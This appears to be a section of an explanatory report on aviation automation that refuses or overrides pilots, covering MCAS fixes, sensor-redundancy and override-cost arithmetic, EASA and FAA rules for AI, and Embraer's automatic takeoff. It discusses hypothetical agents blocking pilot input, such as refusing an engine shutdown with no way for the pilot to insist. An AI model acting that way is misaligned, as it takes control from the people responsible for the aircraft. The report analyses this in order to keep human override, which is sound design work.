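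Before the FAA let the MAX fly again in 2020, it required Boeing to make the software compare both sensors and disable MCAS if their readings differed by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS may now act only once for each episode of high angle of attack, and it can't move the stabiliser too far for the pilots to hold the nose up with the control column. The crew also gets a warning when the sensor readings don't match.

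### What a refusal or an override needs

These cases suggest that any agent blocking or acting against a pilot's input needs sound evidence, must notify the crew, and must give them a way to override it. A system can meet one of these requirements and still fail badly on another, as in Dubai, where the computer correctly detected that the aircraft had touched down.

Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously false reading on one flight in 100,000. A system that trusts this sensor alone will act wrongly about that often. If it acts only when two sensors agree, and they fail independently, both will be wrong on about one flight in 10 billion:

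1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000,000

But if one failure in 1,000 has a cause that affects both sensors in the same way, such as ice, the figure is much worse:

1/100,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000,000

The shared cause makes a false action 100 times more likely than in the first calculation. The Lufthansa A321 had three sensors and still produced the wrong result. Sound evidence therefore has to include different kinds of measurement. Before refusing to shut down an engine, an agent should check the engine's power and temperature as well as its speed. The designers should find out whether those readings share a computer or a power supply.

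A notice to the crew has to include the action they now need to take. In Dubai, "go-around switch inhibited" would have been accurate, but "push the thrust levers" would have been more useful to pilots with seconds left. The message also has to stand out from the other warnings that the same fault produces, and on Lion Air 610 the sensor disagreement did not.

A way out has to be quick enough, and strong enough to reverse what the machine has done. It also has a cost, because a pilot can use it when the machine is right. The numbers below are invented, and they assume that every wrong outcome is equally harmful. In 100 disagreements, suppose the agent is right 95 times and wrong five times. Without an override, five disagreements end badly. Now suppose pilots override the agent in 80 percent of the cases in which it is wrong and 3 percent of those in which it is right:

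bad outcomes = 5 × 0.2 + 95 × 0.03 ≈ 3.9

The override helps. But if pilots also override a correct agent 10 percent of the time, it does harm:

bad outcomes = 5 × 0.2 + 95 × 0.10 = 10.5

With these numbers, the override is no longer worthwhile if pilots wrongly use it in more than about 4 percent of cases where the agent is right. Designers can lower that share by making the override a deliberate act, such as lifting a guard or pushing hard on the control as in a Boeing. A pilot in TransAsia 235's situation might pause at a guarded switch after hearing that the left engine was healthy. The override must still be quick enough for a pilot who has seen flames to act in time.

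This calculation also shows why one fixed rule for all agents would be a mistake. The machine can take over automatically when it is nearly always right and the pilot may be unconscious, as in an F-16 heading for the ground. Language models that complete fewer than three-quarters of emergency procedures correctly are much less reliable, so the pilot should have an easy way to overrule them.

### Where the regulators stand in late 2026

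EASA divides AI in aviation by how much authority it has. The first three levels below leave the decision, or at least the power to stop it, with a person:

| Level | What the system does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Does not deal with the system directly |
| 1 | Supports a person's decision | Decides and carries out every action |
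| 2 | May choose and carry out actions | Oversees it and can override it at any time |
| 3A | Has full authority to decide and act | Monitors it from a distance |
| 3B | Has full authority to decide and act | Takes no part |

An adviser such as Stanford's checklist assistant would fit Level 1. An agent that refused to shut down an engine and gave the pilot no way to insist would not fit Level 2, even with a pilot on board. In the second issue of its machine learning concept paper (2024), EASA keeps the person accountable for everything at Levels 1 and 2, as today, but acknowledges that accountability at Level 3 will require special thought. At a conference in September, EASA (2026) said that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, and presented a list of questions for national authorities that still includes who remains responsible under advanced automation and whether the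 expected human role is realistic.

The concept paper limits how serious the consequences of a learned system's failure can be, as well as how much authority the system can have. Aviation software is graded from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down through B, C and D as the consequences become less serious. For now, EASA will accept systems trained on labelled examples only if the learned part contains nothing at grade A or B. For systems that learn without labels, the learned part can contain nothing above grade D. Designers also may not lower the grade of any item in the learned part, for instance by citing a backup. EASA will therefore not initially consider a learned agent whose mistakes could destroy an airliner, even if a pilot can override it.

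None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025, and its consultation page connects them to the EU's AI Act. The rules cover Levels 1 and 2 and defer reinforcement learning and generative AI, according to the announcement reproduced in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. They therefore don't yet cover language models, which are generative, or most of the agents that use masks and shields, which were trained with reinforcement learning. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments had closed in March and EASA had not yet responded to them. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general rules to each field of aviation.

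In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to Level 3, where the person may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. The draft is guidance for discussion, so it does not permit any agent to fly without a pilot.

In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA plans to work within the existing certification system and proceed in small steps, starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service and so can come to differ from the version the FAA examined. One of its principles is to avoid treating AI as a person, which keeps responsibility with the people and companies who design and use it. This fits section 91.3, but it doesn't settle which of them should be responsible when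 no pilot is on board.

Existing certification depends on tracing everything the software does to a written requirement. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* points out that engineers can't do this in the usual way for a model that learned its behaviour from data. According to the article, manufacturers are likely to seek approval first for narrow functions that they can test thoroughly.

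### Embraer's automatic takeoff

Embraer's automatic take-off system for its E195-E2 jet is the furthest regulators have gone this year with a new automatic function on an airliner, and it involves no reported AI. The system raises the nose at the right speed and controls pitch and bank during the initial climb. The pilots still keep the aircraft straight on the runway. Embraer's head of engineering called it "an automatic system, not an autonomous system" in FlightGlobal's *Embraer underlines safety aspects of automatic rotation and take-off system*.

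Existing takeoff rules assume that a pilot raises the nose. The FAA therefore proposed special conditions, extra requirements for a design the general rules did not foresee (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System*). The FAA also used special conditions for the A320's flight limits in the 1980s. The Embraer conditions, published on 27 October, deal with small errors in the speed at which the software raises the nose. According to AVweb's *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System*, such errors may lengthen a takeoff by no more than 1 percent with both engines working. After an engine failure, they may not lengthen it beyond the published distance. Embraer must also show that the system does not make the aircraft fly unsafely, even when the aircraft is out of trim.

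Embraer says that after a single failure the system disengages without a significant deviation and returns control to the pilots. It also disengages if a pilot pulls back to raise the nose, so pilots can override it with a movement they all know and no extra switch. But that movement is a habit from thousands of manual takeoffs, and a pilot who pulls without thinking will switch the system off just when it is supposed to act. Embraer plans half a day of classroom training to teach crews to leave the controls alone after the call to rotate. If an airline loads more fuel because the software rotates the aircraft so consistently, the runway must still be long enough for a takeoff that the pilot finishes by hand.

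Brazil's regulator, ANAC, has now certified the system. It had adopted its own special condition on the speed errors in September and can apply that condition to other aircraft, according to UA.News' *Brazil certifies automatic takeoff system for Embraer E195-E2* (2026). Embraer announced the certification on 30 November. The Rio Times' *Embraer Wins Approval for Automatic Takeoff* (2026) noted that the company's press release was the only account of it at the time, and the release gave no date for entry into service. The FAA's comment period had closed three days before the announcement, according to AVweb's *Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification*. US approval was still pending, nearly five years after Embraer applied for it.
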